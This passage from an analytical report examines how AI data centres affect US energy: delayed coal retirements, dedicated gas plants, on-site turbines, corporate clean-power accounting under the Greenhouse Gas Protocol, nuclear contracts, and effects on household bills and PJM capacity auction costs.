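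Data centres explain only part of this increase. The EIA also cites a hot summer and new factories. If electricity use by American data centres grew at the worldwide rate of 17%, they used about 30 TWh more than in 2024, roughly a quarter of the 119 TWh rise in total generation. Extra demand alone would not have made gas generation fall by 64 TWh while coal generation rose by 85 TWh. Natural gas prices had also risen by 58%, according to Canary Media, which made coal the cheaper fuel at many plants.

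The clearest large reversal is at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility that serves 10 million people. In February 2026, its board voted to keep open the Kingston and Cumberland coal plants, which have a combined capacity of 3.8 GW. Kingston was due to retire fully by 2027 and Cumberland by 2028. TVA is also going ahead with new gas plants at both sites.

In its official statement, TVA (2026) cites surging demand and the Trump administration's energy policy but does not mention data centres. However, TVA's chief executive attributed much of the growth in demand to AI, according to Truthdig's *The Nation's Largest Public Utility Is Going Back to Coal*, and at the same meeting the board let xAI double the power it takes from the grid. Politics may have mattered as much. Utility Dive reports that President Trump had dismissed three board members and appointed four new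 ones, and that TVA's finance chief credited him with making the decision possible. Data centres helped to justify keeping the plants open, but a different board might still have closed them.

*APS expects sales to double by 2041, plans extending coal use* (Walton, 2026) reports that Arizona Public Service plans to burn coal until 2038 and itself expects industry and data centres to drive peak demand up by about 3.4% a year for 15 years. The plan rests on that forecast, which has the same weaknesses as demand forecasts elsewhere. If many of the data centres never open, the utility could close its coal units sooner, but it would not have to.

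These delays have slowed coal's decline without ending it. Walton (2026), in *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met*, reports that the EIA expects coal use to fall again and renewables to meet most of the growth in demand. A coal unit kept open as a rarely used reserve adds little CO2. The greater risk is that utilities keep running these plants for most of the year because new data centres have used up the cleaner supply.

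### Gas plants for one customer in Louisiana

Entergy Louisiana plans to build ten gas plants for Hyperion, Meta's data centre campus in the north-east of the state. Regulators approved the first three, which total 2,262 MW and cost $3.2 billion, in August 2025 (S&P Global, *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center*, 2025). Entergy and Meta announced the other seven in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the ten plants would together have a capacity of 7.5 GW, which would increase the state's generating capacity by more than 30%. Meta also agreed to help fund up to 2.5 GW of renewable energy and batteries.

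The seven additional plants are not yet certain. Regulators are due to vote on 16 December 2026, and local groups have asked a judge to stop the vote (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

All ten would be combined-cycle plants, according to IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026), so they would emit much less per kilowatt-hour than trailer-mounted turbines. They would still raise Louisiana's AI emissions above the 4.9 Mt that Xie and colleagues project for 2030, a figure based on 18 TWh of electricity at about 270 g/kWh. If new combined-cycle plants supplied all 18 TWh at 350 g/kWh, emissions would be 6.3 Mt, almost 30% more.

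The plants will probably outlast the arrangement that pays for them. According to The Lens, Meta will contribute to the cost of the first three for 15 years, but a gas plant can run for 30 years or more. By the 2040s, Entergy would own a large fleet of plants whose construction was partly paid off, and a new wind or solar farm would have to compete with only their fuel cost. Energy researchers use the term lock-in for a plant that was justified by a few years of urgent need but keeps burning fuel because closing it no longer saves much money.

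### Is on-site gas a reasonable stopgap?

Speed is the main argument for on-site gas, but there are others. A campus with its own plants leaves existing power stations to serve everyone else, which matters in a region as short of capacity as PJM. It also needs no new transmission line, which other customers might have to help pay for. Once the campus is connected to the grid, its generators can replace the usual emergency diesel units. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports that some states require data centres to supply their own power.

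The IEA doubts that on-site generation is always faster than waiting for the grid. Developers still need turbines, permits and a pipeline with spare capacity. The State of New Mexico blocked the pipeline for the 2.45 GW fuel-cell plant, and Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for its gas plant in New Jersey. Thomas estimates that on-site capacity in the United States could reach 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, depending largely on such delays.

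Operators of on-site plants at data centres compete with utilities for gas and turbines, which can raise the cost of power even for people who live far from any data centre.

### Do temporary plants close?

Developers often describe on-site gas as a bridge until the grid connection arrives. That is roughly what happened in the best-known case, xAI's first Colossus campus in Memphis, Tennessee. The company installed more than 400 MW of gas turbines there in 2024 and 2025. It scaled them down after a 150 MW grid connection opened, according to the IEA.

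However, the company's total use of on-site gas kept growing. For its second campus nearby, it put turbines on trailers across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and had 69 of them by August 2026, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026). Regulators approved 41 permanent gas turbines in March to replace them, but construction delays have kept the temporary ones in use during a legal dispute over their pollution. Thomas counts 1,498 MW of operating gas capacity across the two campuses.

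Plans elsewhere vary. At Abilene in Texas, Crusoe intends to use its turbines as backup once the grid connection is large enough. Meta's 366 MW gas plant in El Paso will serve only its data centre for five years, after which the local utility will probably seek to connect the plant to the grid. In Bowling Green, Ohio, Meta has a ten-year contract for on-site gas power, although its campus is a few hundred feet from a large substation. Almost all of these plants are too new to show what their owners will do when they can choose between grid power and on-site gas.

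BloombergNEF warns that temporary gas plants may keep running well into the future because their power can be cheaper than the grid's. At a gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, for example, a turbine with an efficiency of 40% burns about $34 of fuel per megawatt-hour. Once the owner has paid for the turbine, running it can cost less than buying grid power at $60 per megawatt-hour.

A large fixed fee for the grid connection can reduce what a campus saves by generating its own power, because it pays the fee whether or not it uses the grid. A permit that limits the turbines' running hours after the connection opens would be a more reliable way to curb their use. A 1 GW campus supplied entirely by turbines at 500 g/kWh would emit 17.5 Mt of CO2 over five years and 105 Mt over thirty.

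### What solar and batteries could do instead

Renewables have supplied very little on-site power so far, according to BloombergNEF, because they need more land than gas plants and developers cannot raise their output on demand. Thomas finds that companies often promise clean power for later but nearly always build gas first. Batteries are common at these sites, but they are mostly used to smooth sudden changes in load. Those at Bowling Green can supply 339 MW for two hours, which is not long enough to power a data centre overnight.

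Running a large campus on solar power alone would need a very large site. In West Texas, a solar farm produces about 28% of its maximum output over a year, so matching the campus's annual 7 TWh would take nearly 3 GW of panels covering roughly 15,000 to 20,000 acres, about twice the size of the site Amazon is developing in the region. The campus would also need about 11 GWh of batteries to get through a 14-hour winter night, and more storage or some gas generation to get through several cloudy days in a row.

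Using solar to burn less gas is much easier. A 1 GW solar farm would produce about 2.5 TWh a year, and the campus could use nearly all of it as it was generated. This would reduce on-site emissions by about a third, from 3.9 to 2.5 Mt a year at 550 g/kWh. Doubling the panels and adding enough batteries to store the midday surplus for the evening could cut emissions by nearly two-thirds. The developer would spend much less on fuel but would still have to buy almost as many turbines, because the turbines must supply the whole campus during long cloudy spells. Amazon is exploring solar power and batteries for its West Texas site, Day and Chediak report, but has not committed to either.

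## Do technology companies' clean-power purchases offset their demand?

Most of the clean power that technology companies buy comes from wind and solar farms far from their data centres. A company that buys wind power in Texas can report almost no emissions from electricity, even if its campus in Virginia runs on a grid that burns a lot of gas. *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* (Holder, 2026) reports that Amazon bought enough clean power to match its worldwide use, yet its emissions still rose. Amazon also runs delivery vans and constructs buildings, so electricity may not account for the whole increase.

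### Two ways to count the same electricity

Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards that divides emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 is what a company emits itself, for example by burning gas in its own turbines. Scope 2 is what power plants emit to make the electricity the company buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of the company's supply chain, including the manufacture of chips. Clean-power purchases reduce Scope 2 emissions, so they cannot cancel the Scope 1 emissions from a company's own gas turbines.

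Companies have to calculate Scope 2 in two ways, as GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity that the company has contracted to buy:

location-based emissions = electricity used × grid average

market-based emissions = contracted electricity × its emission rate + remaining electricity × residual mix

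The residual mix is the average carbon intensity of the electricity that nobody has claimed through a contract. Suppose a grid generates 100 TWh a year and emits 40 Mt, an average of 400 g/kWh. If buyers have claimed 20 TWh of its wind and solar power, the other 80 TWh accounts for all 40 Mt, and the residual mix is 500 g/kWh.

On this grid, the 1 GW campus from earlier sections would use 7 TWh a year and have location-based emissions of 2.8 Mt. If its owner buys clean power for 6.3 TWh, only 0.7 TWh remains, and the market-based figure is 0.35 Mt. Buying clean power for all 7 TWh would bring that figure to zero, although the campus draws the same electricity from the same grid in each case.

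### Certificates and power purchase agreements

A wind or solar farm usually receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates. The farm can sell the certificate separately from the electricity, and the buyer can claim the clean power. Certificates sold this way often cost only a few dollars each, so the income seldom determines whether a developer can afford to build a wind farm. *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, by Xu, Ricks and colleagues, reports that past studies found buying these certificates led to little or no extra clean generation.

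A power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy the output of a particular plant, can do more. In a physical agreement, the plant supplies the buyer through the grid. In a virtual one, the plant sells its electricity on its local market, and the developer and the technology company settle the difference between the market price and an agreed fixed price. If the fixed price is $45 per megawatt-hour, the company pays the developer $10 when the market price is $35 and receives $10 when it is $55. The developer gets a steady income, which helps it borrow money for construction, and the company gets the certificates. Huang and colleagues find that virtual agreements have become large technology firms' main choice.

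### Three tests of a purchase

Additionality means that the clean generation would not have existed without the purchase. It is the hardest condition to prove, because nobody can observe what a developer would have done without the contract. A new plant is better evidence than an old one, but the developer might have built it anyway. An old plant can qualify if it would have closed without the buyer.

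Deliverability means that the clean-power plant's electricity could plausibly reach the data centre. The Texas grid has only small links to its neighbours, so a wind farm there cannot reduce the output of a gas plant in Virginia. The current rules treat the United States as one market, so a company can still count Texas wind power against the demand of a data centre in Virginia.

Under hourly matching, the plant generates power in the same hours that the data centre uses electricity. Under today's annual matching, a company can count surplus solar power from noon in June against a shortage at midnight in December.

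The difference between annual and hourly matching is easiest to see over one day. Suppose the campus draws a constant 800 MW and its owner contracts with a solar farm that generates as much electricity over 24 hours as the campus uses.

| Time | Campus use | Solar output | Solar used in the same hour | Needed from other plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight–6 am | 4,800 MWh | 0 | 0 | 4,800 MWh |
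| 6–7 am and 5–6 pm | 1,600 MWh | 640 MWh | 640 MWh | 960 MWh |
| 7 am–5 pm | 8,000 MWh | 18,560 MWh | 8,000 MWh | 0 |
| 6 pm–midnight | 4,800 MWh | 0 | 0 | 4,800 MWh |
| Whole day | 19,200 MWh | 19,200 MWh | 8,640 MWh | 10,560 MWh |

The solar farm generates as much electricity over the day as the campus uses, so the owner can claim 100% solar power. When generation and demand are matched hour by hour, however, the farm supplies only 45% of the campus's electricity. It meets all of the demand for 10 hours, part of it for two and none for the other 12.

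If gas plants emitting 450 g/kWh fill the gap, they emit about 4,750 tonnes that day. The 10,560 MWh of surplus solar goes to other customers, and it fully offsets those emissions if it displaces equally dirty gas power. It offsets less on a grid that already has plenty of solar at midday. If it avoids only 100 g/kWh there, it offsets 1,056 tonnes, less than a quarter of the gas plants' emissions.

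On-site solar panels have the same limitation. *Grid-Interactive Operation of Solar-Integrated Data Centers for Coordinated Local and System-Level Decarbonization* (2026) finds that, in a year-long California case, on-site solar reduced a data centre's total emissions but could raise the average carbon intensity of the power it still took from the grid. This was because the panels mostly replaced grid electricity at hours when it was already clean. Batteries and selling surplus solar power to the grid reduced the problem.

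### What annual and hourly matching do to emissions

Xu and colleagues tested these strategies in a model of the western United States that finds the cheapest combination of power plants, storage and transmission lines that meets demand and complies with state laws. They then required some commercial and industrial customers in California and the Mountain West to buy enough clean power from new plants in their own zone to match their electricity use, either over the year or in each hour.

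Annual matching had almost no long-run effect on emissions, even though every plant was new and local. Solar and wind were already cheap enough for developers to build without these customers. If the market would support 10 GW of new solar and a technology company contracts for 2 GW of it, other developers may build only 8 GW, leaving the total unchanged.

Hourly matching cut emissions significantly. Customers had to find clean power on winter nights as well as sunny afternoons, so they bought long-duration storage and steady sources that the market would not otherwise have supported. According to Princeton Engineering's summary of the published study, hourly matching was the only strategy studied that consistently lowered emissions across the system.

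Hourly matching could also add more than $20 per megawatt-hour to customers' electricity costs, while annual matching added almost nothing. At $20, the extra cost for the 7 TWh campus would be $140 million a year, or a little over 1% of the $10 billion to $12 billion it might earn. An AI company could probably afford that more easily than a steelmaker.

The near-zero result for annual matching depends on policy. The model assumed the generous American tax credits of 2023. Those credits were cut in 2025, so some projects may now need a corporate contract to go ahead. In a scenario with a binding clean-electricity standard for the whole system, Xu and colleagues found that annual matching was the cheapest way to cut more carbon, though the total reduction was modest. *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies*, a study by the American power-industry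 research institute EPRI, similarly finds that hourly purchases can reduce emissions, but that the effect varies with policy, region and the technologies available.

Studies of plants that make hydrogen from electricity support the same conclusion. *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025) summarises research in which hourly matching reliably avoided an increase in grid emissions, while annual matching did so only on some grids and for some flexible plants. Hourly matching is likely to be more expensive for most data centres, because they keep running on windless nights, when a hydrogen plant can shut down.

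### Would it be better to buy clean power on a dirtier grid?

Critics of hourly matching argue that a company should spend its money where it avoids the most carbon. A solar farm that displaces coal power at 800 g/kWh avoids twice as much carbon per unit of electricity as one that displaces gas at 400 g/kWh. The first farm would still avoid more even if only 60% of its output were additional. In 2023, the software company Salesforce agreed to buy power from small clean-energy projects in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia, although current rules give it no credit for them in Scope 2.

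*Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (Avila, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies match tonnes of carbon instead of megawatt-hours. A company would multiply its data centre's electricity use by the local marginal emission rate and calculate the credit for clean plants in the same way.

In one example, a 45 MW data centre has a clean plant and a fossil plant nearby. The clean plant is cheaper, but a crowded power line limits how much it can send, so it supplies 15 MW and the fossil plant supplies 30 MW, emitting 27 tonnes an hour. Because of how power divides between the lines, meeting one more megawatt of demand would require two more megawatts of fossil power and one less of clean power. The marginal emissions rate is therefore 1.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, twice the fossil plant's own rate. An extra megawatt of capacity on the crowded line would save 2.7 tonnes an hour,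 but a clean-energy certificate would not count any of this saving.

The method gives the data centre a footprint of 81 tonnes an hour, three times what the power plants emit. Avila and colleagues assign minus 54 tonnes to the power lines so that the total matches the plants' emissions. This is mathematically consistent, but a company may find it hard to explain why its data centre is responsible for more carbon than the whole grid emits. The researchers work for Meta, which has backed this approach.

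Xu and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They found that matching by short-run marginal emission rates was as ineffective as annual matching, because in both cases the contracted plants mostly replaced similar ones that other developers would have built. But they required every purchase to be local, so they did not test the strongest case for carbon matching, a purchase on a distant and much dirtier grid. That purchase could cut more carbon if the project there depended on the company's money.

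### The dispute over the accounting rules

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's draft revision would require large companies to match their clean-power claims to their electricity use in each hour, and to buy from plants that could plausibly deliver power to their sites. It would exempt most organisations from the hourly rule and let companies without hourly data estimate it from standard load patterns. Existing long-term contracts might remain eligible, and the draft does not explicitly require plants to be new.

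A public consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) gives the ratings for hourly matching.

| Respondents | Support | Little or no support |
|---|---|---|
| All 909 who gave a rating | 22% | 70% |
| Companies (429) | 12% | 82% |
| Industry groups (76) | 12% | 82% |
| Non-profit groups (71) | 49% | 45% |
| Academic and research bodies (31) | 48% | 45% |
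| Data and software providers (21) | 81% | 19% |

These numbers reflect who chose to reply. Nearly half the ratings came from companies, many of which would face extra work and higher reported emissions under hourly accounting, while the software providers could sell the tools for it. Support was 30% in Europe, 16% in North America and 15% in Eastern Asia.

Among opponents, 87% worried that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean power, and 84% wanted hourly matching to be optional. Some doubted that it would make the accounts more accurate, since nobody can trace electricity through a grid at any timescale. Supporters most often objected to companies claiming to use solar power at night. Many energy researchers also want the rules to require companies to buy from new plants, because a company could otherwise meet the hourly test by contracting with an old nuclear or hydropower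 plant.

The large technology companies are divided over what their clean-power purchases should match. Xu and colleagues list Google and Microsoft among the buyers that plan to match their electricity use as closely as possible in time, and Amazon and Meta among those that aim to match emissions.

The Protocol's standards board has moved towards a compromise. The minutes of its July 2026 meeting, GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), show that a large majority of members favoured developing two separate market-based measures. One would apply strict tests of when and where the power is generated and whether it comes from new supply. The other would keep annual matching, with wide or no geographic limits, to attract as many buyers as possible. The board has not yet decided whether companies must report both. If the looser measure remains acceptable for advertising and climate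 targets, many companies will have little reason to pay to meet the stricter one.

The Protocol's new rules are planned for the last quarter of 2028, after another consultation in the second quarter of 2027 (GHG Protocol, 2026). The Protocol is merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. Hourly figures may appear sooner through the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that the initiative will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation by the hour.

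### What the four companies report

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have each said that they match all their electricity use with clean or renewable purchases over a year. Their emissions are much higher when calculated by the location-based method than by the market-based one. Meta's data centres had market-based emissions of 273 tonnes in 2022, but location-based emissions of about 3.8 million tonnes. Microsoft reported about 0.3 million tonnes by the market-based method for its 2024 financial year and about 10 million by the location-based one. Google's figures for 2024 were about 3 million and 11 million tonnes, respectively.

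Google's market-based figure is well above zero because it buys more clean power than it uses in some regions and less in others, and the accounting rules do not let a surplus in Europe cancel a shortage in Asia. Google is the only one of the four that has long published an hourly score for each region. In 2024, it matched 66% of its electricity with carbon-free power on the same grid in the same hour. The score was about 70% in North America and 83% in Europe, but only 12% in Asia-Pacific. These scores include clean power that the grid supplies to everyone, so they do not measure what Google's own contracts added.

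The industry as a whole shows a similar gap. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, found that digital companies in East Asia and the Pacific got 18.5% of their electricity from renewables, compared with 68% in North America, according to Eco-Business' *Chinese and US tech firms drive bulk of digital power use*. Buyers in much of Asia have fewer wind and solar projects to choose from, and in some countries a monopoly utility limits direct contracts.

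Better records would make it easier to check companies' claims that their clean-power purchases offset their demand. Google now tracks clean energy with certificates that record the hour of generation, according to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026). A certificate for power generated at noon could not cover a data centre's use at midnight.

### Which deals add supply?

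Technology companies have also signed large contracts for nuclear power, which easily passes the hourly test because it runs day and night. The contracts differ greatly in how much electricity they add to the grid.

| Buyer and plant | Capacity | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Restart of a reactor that closed in 2019 |
| Google: Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | Restart of a plant that closed in 2020 |
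| Google: Kairos Power reactors | 500 MW by 2035 | New plants of a new design |
| Amazon: X-energy reactors, Washington state | 320 MW at first | New plants of a new design |
| Amazon: Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | 1,920 MW | Mostly a contract with a running plant |
| Meta: Clinton, Illinois | 1,121 MW | A running plant, with a 30 MW upgrade |
| Meta: Vistra plants, mainly in Ohio | More than 2,100 MW, plus upgrades | Running plants, with 433 MW of upgrades |

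Contracts with running plants cover more than 5 GW in this table, while the two restarts total 1.45 GW. The restarts are the clearest near-term additions, since neither plant was generating when the companies signed. At a load factor of 90%, Crane would produce about 6.6 TWh a year, nearly enough for the 1 GW campus. New reactors could add more later, but Kairos and X-energy have yet to build a commercial plant, and reactor projects often finish years late.

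A contract with a running plant can still preserve supply if the plant would otherwise close. Clinton's owner came close to shutting it in 2017, before Illinois agreed to subsidise it, and Meta's contract begins when that subsidy ends in 2027. There is less reason to think that Susquehanna needed its contract to stay open, because a large nuclear plant in a region short of power would have had other buyers.

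Geothermal deals are smaller but mostly involve new plants. In Nevada, Google has agreed to pay the extra cost of 115 MW of geothermal power from Fervo Energy through a special arrangement with the local utility. Meta has an agreement with Sage Geosystems for up to 150 MW.

Storage can move surplus wind or solar power to the hours when a data centre lacks it. Huang and colleagues report that Meta is adding a 50 MW, four-hour battery to a solar farm in New Mexico. The IEA describes a data centre operator's agreement for a much larger battery project, with four times the energy capacity of the previous record-holder. This appears to be Google's project with Form Energy in Minnesota, where the battery would supply 300 MW for 100 hours, long enough to cover several calm, cloudy days. A battery generates no electricity, so its effect on emissions depends on which plants charge it and which plants'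 output it replaces.

### Do data centres crowd out other buyers?

If the supply of clean power is fixed, a new contract may only change who can claim that power. *Carbon-Aware Data Center Workload Allocation* (2026) calls this contract reshuffling. Suppose a town buys 5 TWh a year from a hydropower plant, and a technology company offers more for the same electricity. The town switches to gas power. The company's reported emissions fall and the town's rise, but the hydropower and gas plants generate as much as before.

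PJM has the highest risk of this among the large American markets, because technology companies there are buying the output of nuclear plants that already serve the region. Those contracts reduce PJM's 6.8 GW shortfall only where they pay for upgrades. Crane will add 835 MW, only about an eighth of the shortfall.

The evidence that purchases add new supply is stronger in Iowa, where Google's contract supports a power plant's restart, and in Nevada, where it pays for geothermal power that the utility would probably not have bought at that price. Texas is harder to judge. Developers can build wind and solar farms there quickly, so data centres are less likely to leave other buyers without clean power. But many of those farms would have been built anyway, and annual matching achieves least in such cases.

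In Ireland, data centres' electricity use and the country's wind generation each grew by roughly 4 TWh between 2017 and 2023. Some of the new wind farms may have depended on technology companies' contracts, but the growth in data centre demand left little of the additional wind power to replace the gas that other customers used.

Technology companies' clean-power purchases may crowd out other buyers most severely in the parts of Asia where clean power is scarce and AI is growing fast, such as Malaysia and Singapore. A data centre that buys the power from one of the few available solar projects there may leave a local factory without clean power, unless the purchase leads a developer to build another project.

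## Do data centres raise other customers' electricity bills?

Data centres raise other customers' bills if they pay less than the cost they add to the power system, and lower them if they pay more. Up to 2024, they seem to have had little effect on American household electricity prices or lowered them slightly. They have since made electricity more expensive in the PJM grid region, where spare capacity has run out.

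### When new demand lowers the price

New demand spreads the fixed costs of power plants and lines over more sales, but it can also add costs. For example, a system with costs of $1,000 million a year and sales of 10 TWh has an average price of 10 cents per kWh. Selling another 2 TWh to data centres would raise that average if it added more than $200 million a year in costs, and lower it if it added less.

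| Added cost | Total cost | Total sales | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000m | 12 TWh | 8.3 cents |
| $200m | $1,200m | 12 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| $400m | $1,400m | 12 TWh | 11.7 cents |

The average price stays the same if the data centres add $200 million in costs, which is 10 cents for each extra kilowatt-hour. In general, the average price falls if the added cost per extra kilowatt-hour is below the current average price, and rises if it is above.

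A lower average price does not guarantee lower household bills, because large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour. Suppose the data centres add $180 million to the system's costs but pay only $160 million, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The average price falls from 10 cents to 9.8 cents, but the other customers must cover the remaining $1,020 million for their 10 TWh, so their price rises to 10.2 cents.

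In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, a study from the research institute EPRI, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) argue that supplying new demand has usually cost less than the average price customers pay. In the American Northeast, wholesale power cost around 4 cents per kWh in the mid-2010s, while customers paid more than 10. If the region also needs a new gas plant, its fixed costs add less than 4 cents, even after a recent 60% rise in the price of such plants, so the total stays below 10 cents. This estimate excludes new power lines, which can be a large cost for a remote campus.

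### Prices up to 2024

*The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026) reports that American electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024. Google's charitable arm helped to fund this Columbia University review. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew. In Virginia, where data centres use more than 20% of the electricity, prices rose at close to the average rate. California had much less data-centre growth for its size, yet its prices rose by about 40%, largely because of wildfire costs.

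These comparisons don't show that data centres kept prices down. Developers may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap, in which case growth and low prices would occur together even if each new data centre raised prices a little.

### The highway study

Watten and colleagues tried to get around this problem with an instrumental variable, something that affects where data centres are built but has no other link to electricity prices. They used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. Data centres need fibre, and long-distance fibre cables often run beside these highways. The planners could not have based their 1947 plans on electricity prices in 2020.

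The researchers first predicted each state's data-centre capacity from its planned highways. They then compared household electricity prices with this predicted capacity instead of actual capacity, allowing for differences in population, economic output and household electricity use. They concluded that doubling data-centre capacity cut household prices by 3.5% in 2015–2024, and that the growth in capacity from 2019 to 2024 cut them by about 6%.

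The 6% is the study's coefficient, 0.035, multiplied by 1.6, the average growth in capacity in customers' states. Watten and colleagues describe the 1.6 as 160% growth, but they measured it on a scale that works like a natural logarithm, where 1.6 means roughly fivefold growth. A doubling is 0.69 on that scale, so it would lower prices by 2.4%, not 3.5%.

The main coefficient therefore does imply a total fall of about 6%, but only with a much larger expansion. The size of the coefficient is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval is compatible with a total fall of anywhere from about 2% to 18%. Using only data from 2019 to 2024 gives a coefficient of 0.017, which implies a fall of roughly 2.7% for the same growth.

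The study's use of highway length as an instrument is open to doubt. States with long highways tend to be large, and large states often have cheap land for power plants and wind farms. Cheap land could lower electricity prices regardless of data centres, and the study does not control for land area.

The highway plan also never changes, so the researchers could not use it to compare a state with itself over time. Instead, they compared states within 16 regions. California, Florida, New York and Texas are each the only state in their region, so they add almost nothing to the highway comparison, even though Texas is central to AI's growth.

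Highways are also a fairly weak predictor of data centres. The F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 7.9 in the main estimate, and researchers normally want at least 10. This is a smaller problem, because Watten and colleagues used a test that works with weak instruments, and the F statistic for 2019–2024 alone is 21.6.

Other results in the study are much smaller. Comparing each state with itself over time, without the highways, gives a coefficient less than a tenth as large, and looking only at changes from one year to the next gives no effect. The researchers suggest that savings take years to reach customers. That is plausible, but a lasting difference between large and small states would produce the same pattern. The study is good evidence that data centres did not raise household prices much before 2025, but weaker evidence that they lowered them by 6%.

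Watten and colleagues warn that the effect could reverse if turbines and transformers run short, or if data centres never use the power a utility has prepared for them. In a shorter brief, they add that the results may not apply to today's much larger AI campuses. EPRI gets much of its funding from electric utilities, which earn more when demand grows and they can build. That is a good reason for independent researchers to repeat the analysis with other instruments.

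### What data centres add to PJM's capacity bill

PJM's capacity auction pays every successful power plant in an area the same price. That price depends on how much capacity the region needs and how much plant owners offer. When supply is tight, a small increase in demand can raise the price paid to all of these plants, including those that opened decades ago. The price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), and rose more than ninefold in the next auction.

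PJM's independent market monitor, a company called Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much of each auction's cost is due to data centres.

| Year of supply | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Cost due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7bn | $9.3bn |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1bn | $7.3bn |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4bn | $6.5bn |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4bn | $6.3bn |

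The monitor attributes $29.4 billion (46%) of the $63.6 billion in capacity costs across the four auctions to data centres, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) estimates data centres' effect on auction costs by comparing results with and without them in PJM's demand forecast. To calculate what the auction would have cost without them, the monitor removes both existing and forecast data centres and keeps the supply of power plants the same.

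Most of the $6.3 billion difference probably comes from the higher price rather than the extra capacity. In July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity at $325 per megawatt-day, or $16.4 billion a year. If it had needed 10% less without data centres, it would have saved only $1.6 billion at the same price. Saving the full $6.3 billion would also have required the price to fall to about $222. Other customers would then have paid $4.7 billion less for the capacity they needed anyway.

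Households will therefore share the $29.4 billion with factories, offices and data centres, which also buy capacity. But an unbuilt data centre pays nothing, and if it never opens, existing customers bear the cost of the capacity PJM bought for it.

The calculation also describes a short-run effect. Some data centres in Virginia have been running for about twenty years. Without them, owners would have built fewer power plants or closed more old ones, so capacity would have cost more than the monitor's figures imply. The estimate is more convincing for recent growth, which came too quickly for new plants to keep up.

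A price cap of about $325 per megawatt-day, which grew out of an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has kept these costs from going higher. The monitor estimates that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over the first two auctions it covered, including $9.9 billion in the auction for 2027/28, according to Utility Dive. The cap probably also helps explain why the share of costs due to data centres has fallen since the first auction, because it keeps the actual price closer to what it would have been without data centres.

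Capacity made up about 16% of PJM's wholesale power costs in 2025, up from 6.5% a year earlier, according to Utility Dive (2026). Total costs rose from $43.5 billion to $67 billion over the same period. Capacity accounts for about a third of that rise, and the price of electricity itself for more than half. Data centres push up electricity prices too, because PJM has to run more expensive plants to supply them, but fuel prices and the weather also affect them.

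The monitor estimates that data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale price through capacity charges from January to July 2026, or 9% of the total, according to Utility Dive (2026). The total wholesale price rose by 46% compared with the same months of 2025, from $79.57 to $116.53. Data centres' capacity charges could explain at most 28% of that increase, and only if they had added nothing to the price in 2025.

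### Is the auction itself to blame?

Some analysts say that PJM's auction made a manageable rise in demand very expensive. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, an analysis for the research company SemiAnalysis, blame the auction's design and PJM's modelling for most of the roughly 20% rise in the region's power bills. They spent six months rebuilding the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells access to the rebuilt model, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

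PJM's rules did affect the price. The auction for 2025/26, in which the price jumped, was also the first to use a new method that gave many plants credit for less capacity. But the effect of the rules depends on demand, because buying a few gigawatts more than a region needs costs little when plants are plentiful and a great deal when they are scarce. Some of the $12 billion may overlap with the cost that the monitor attributes to data centres, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

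High prices are harder to defend if they don't bring new plants. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy said the July result showed the system was failing to attract them. According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, investors hold back because they don't know how much data-centre demand will arrive and because PJM keeps considering major changes to the market. The price cap may also discourage investors, but without it customers would be paying billions more, mostly for existing plants.

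### Why the two sets of findings can both be right

The highway study's data end in 2024, before PJM's first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025, so they cannot reflect the increase.

The two calculations also make different assumptions about supply. Watten and colleagues estimate the effect of new demand when utilities have time to build for it, while the market monitor estimates the effect when the supply of plants is fixed. In an appendix, the EPRI researchers themselves note that a large rise in demand can make competitive markets more expensive because existing plants then earn higher prices too, as happens in PJM's capacity auction.

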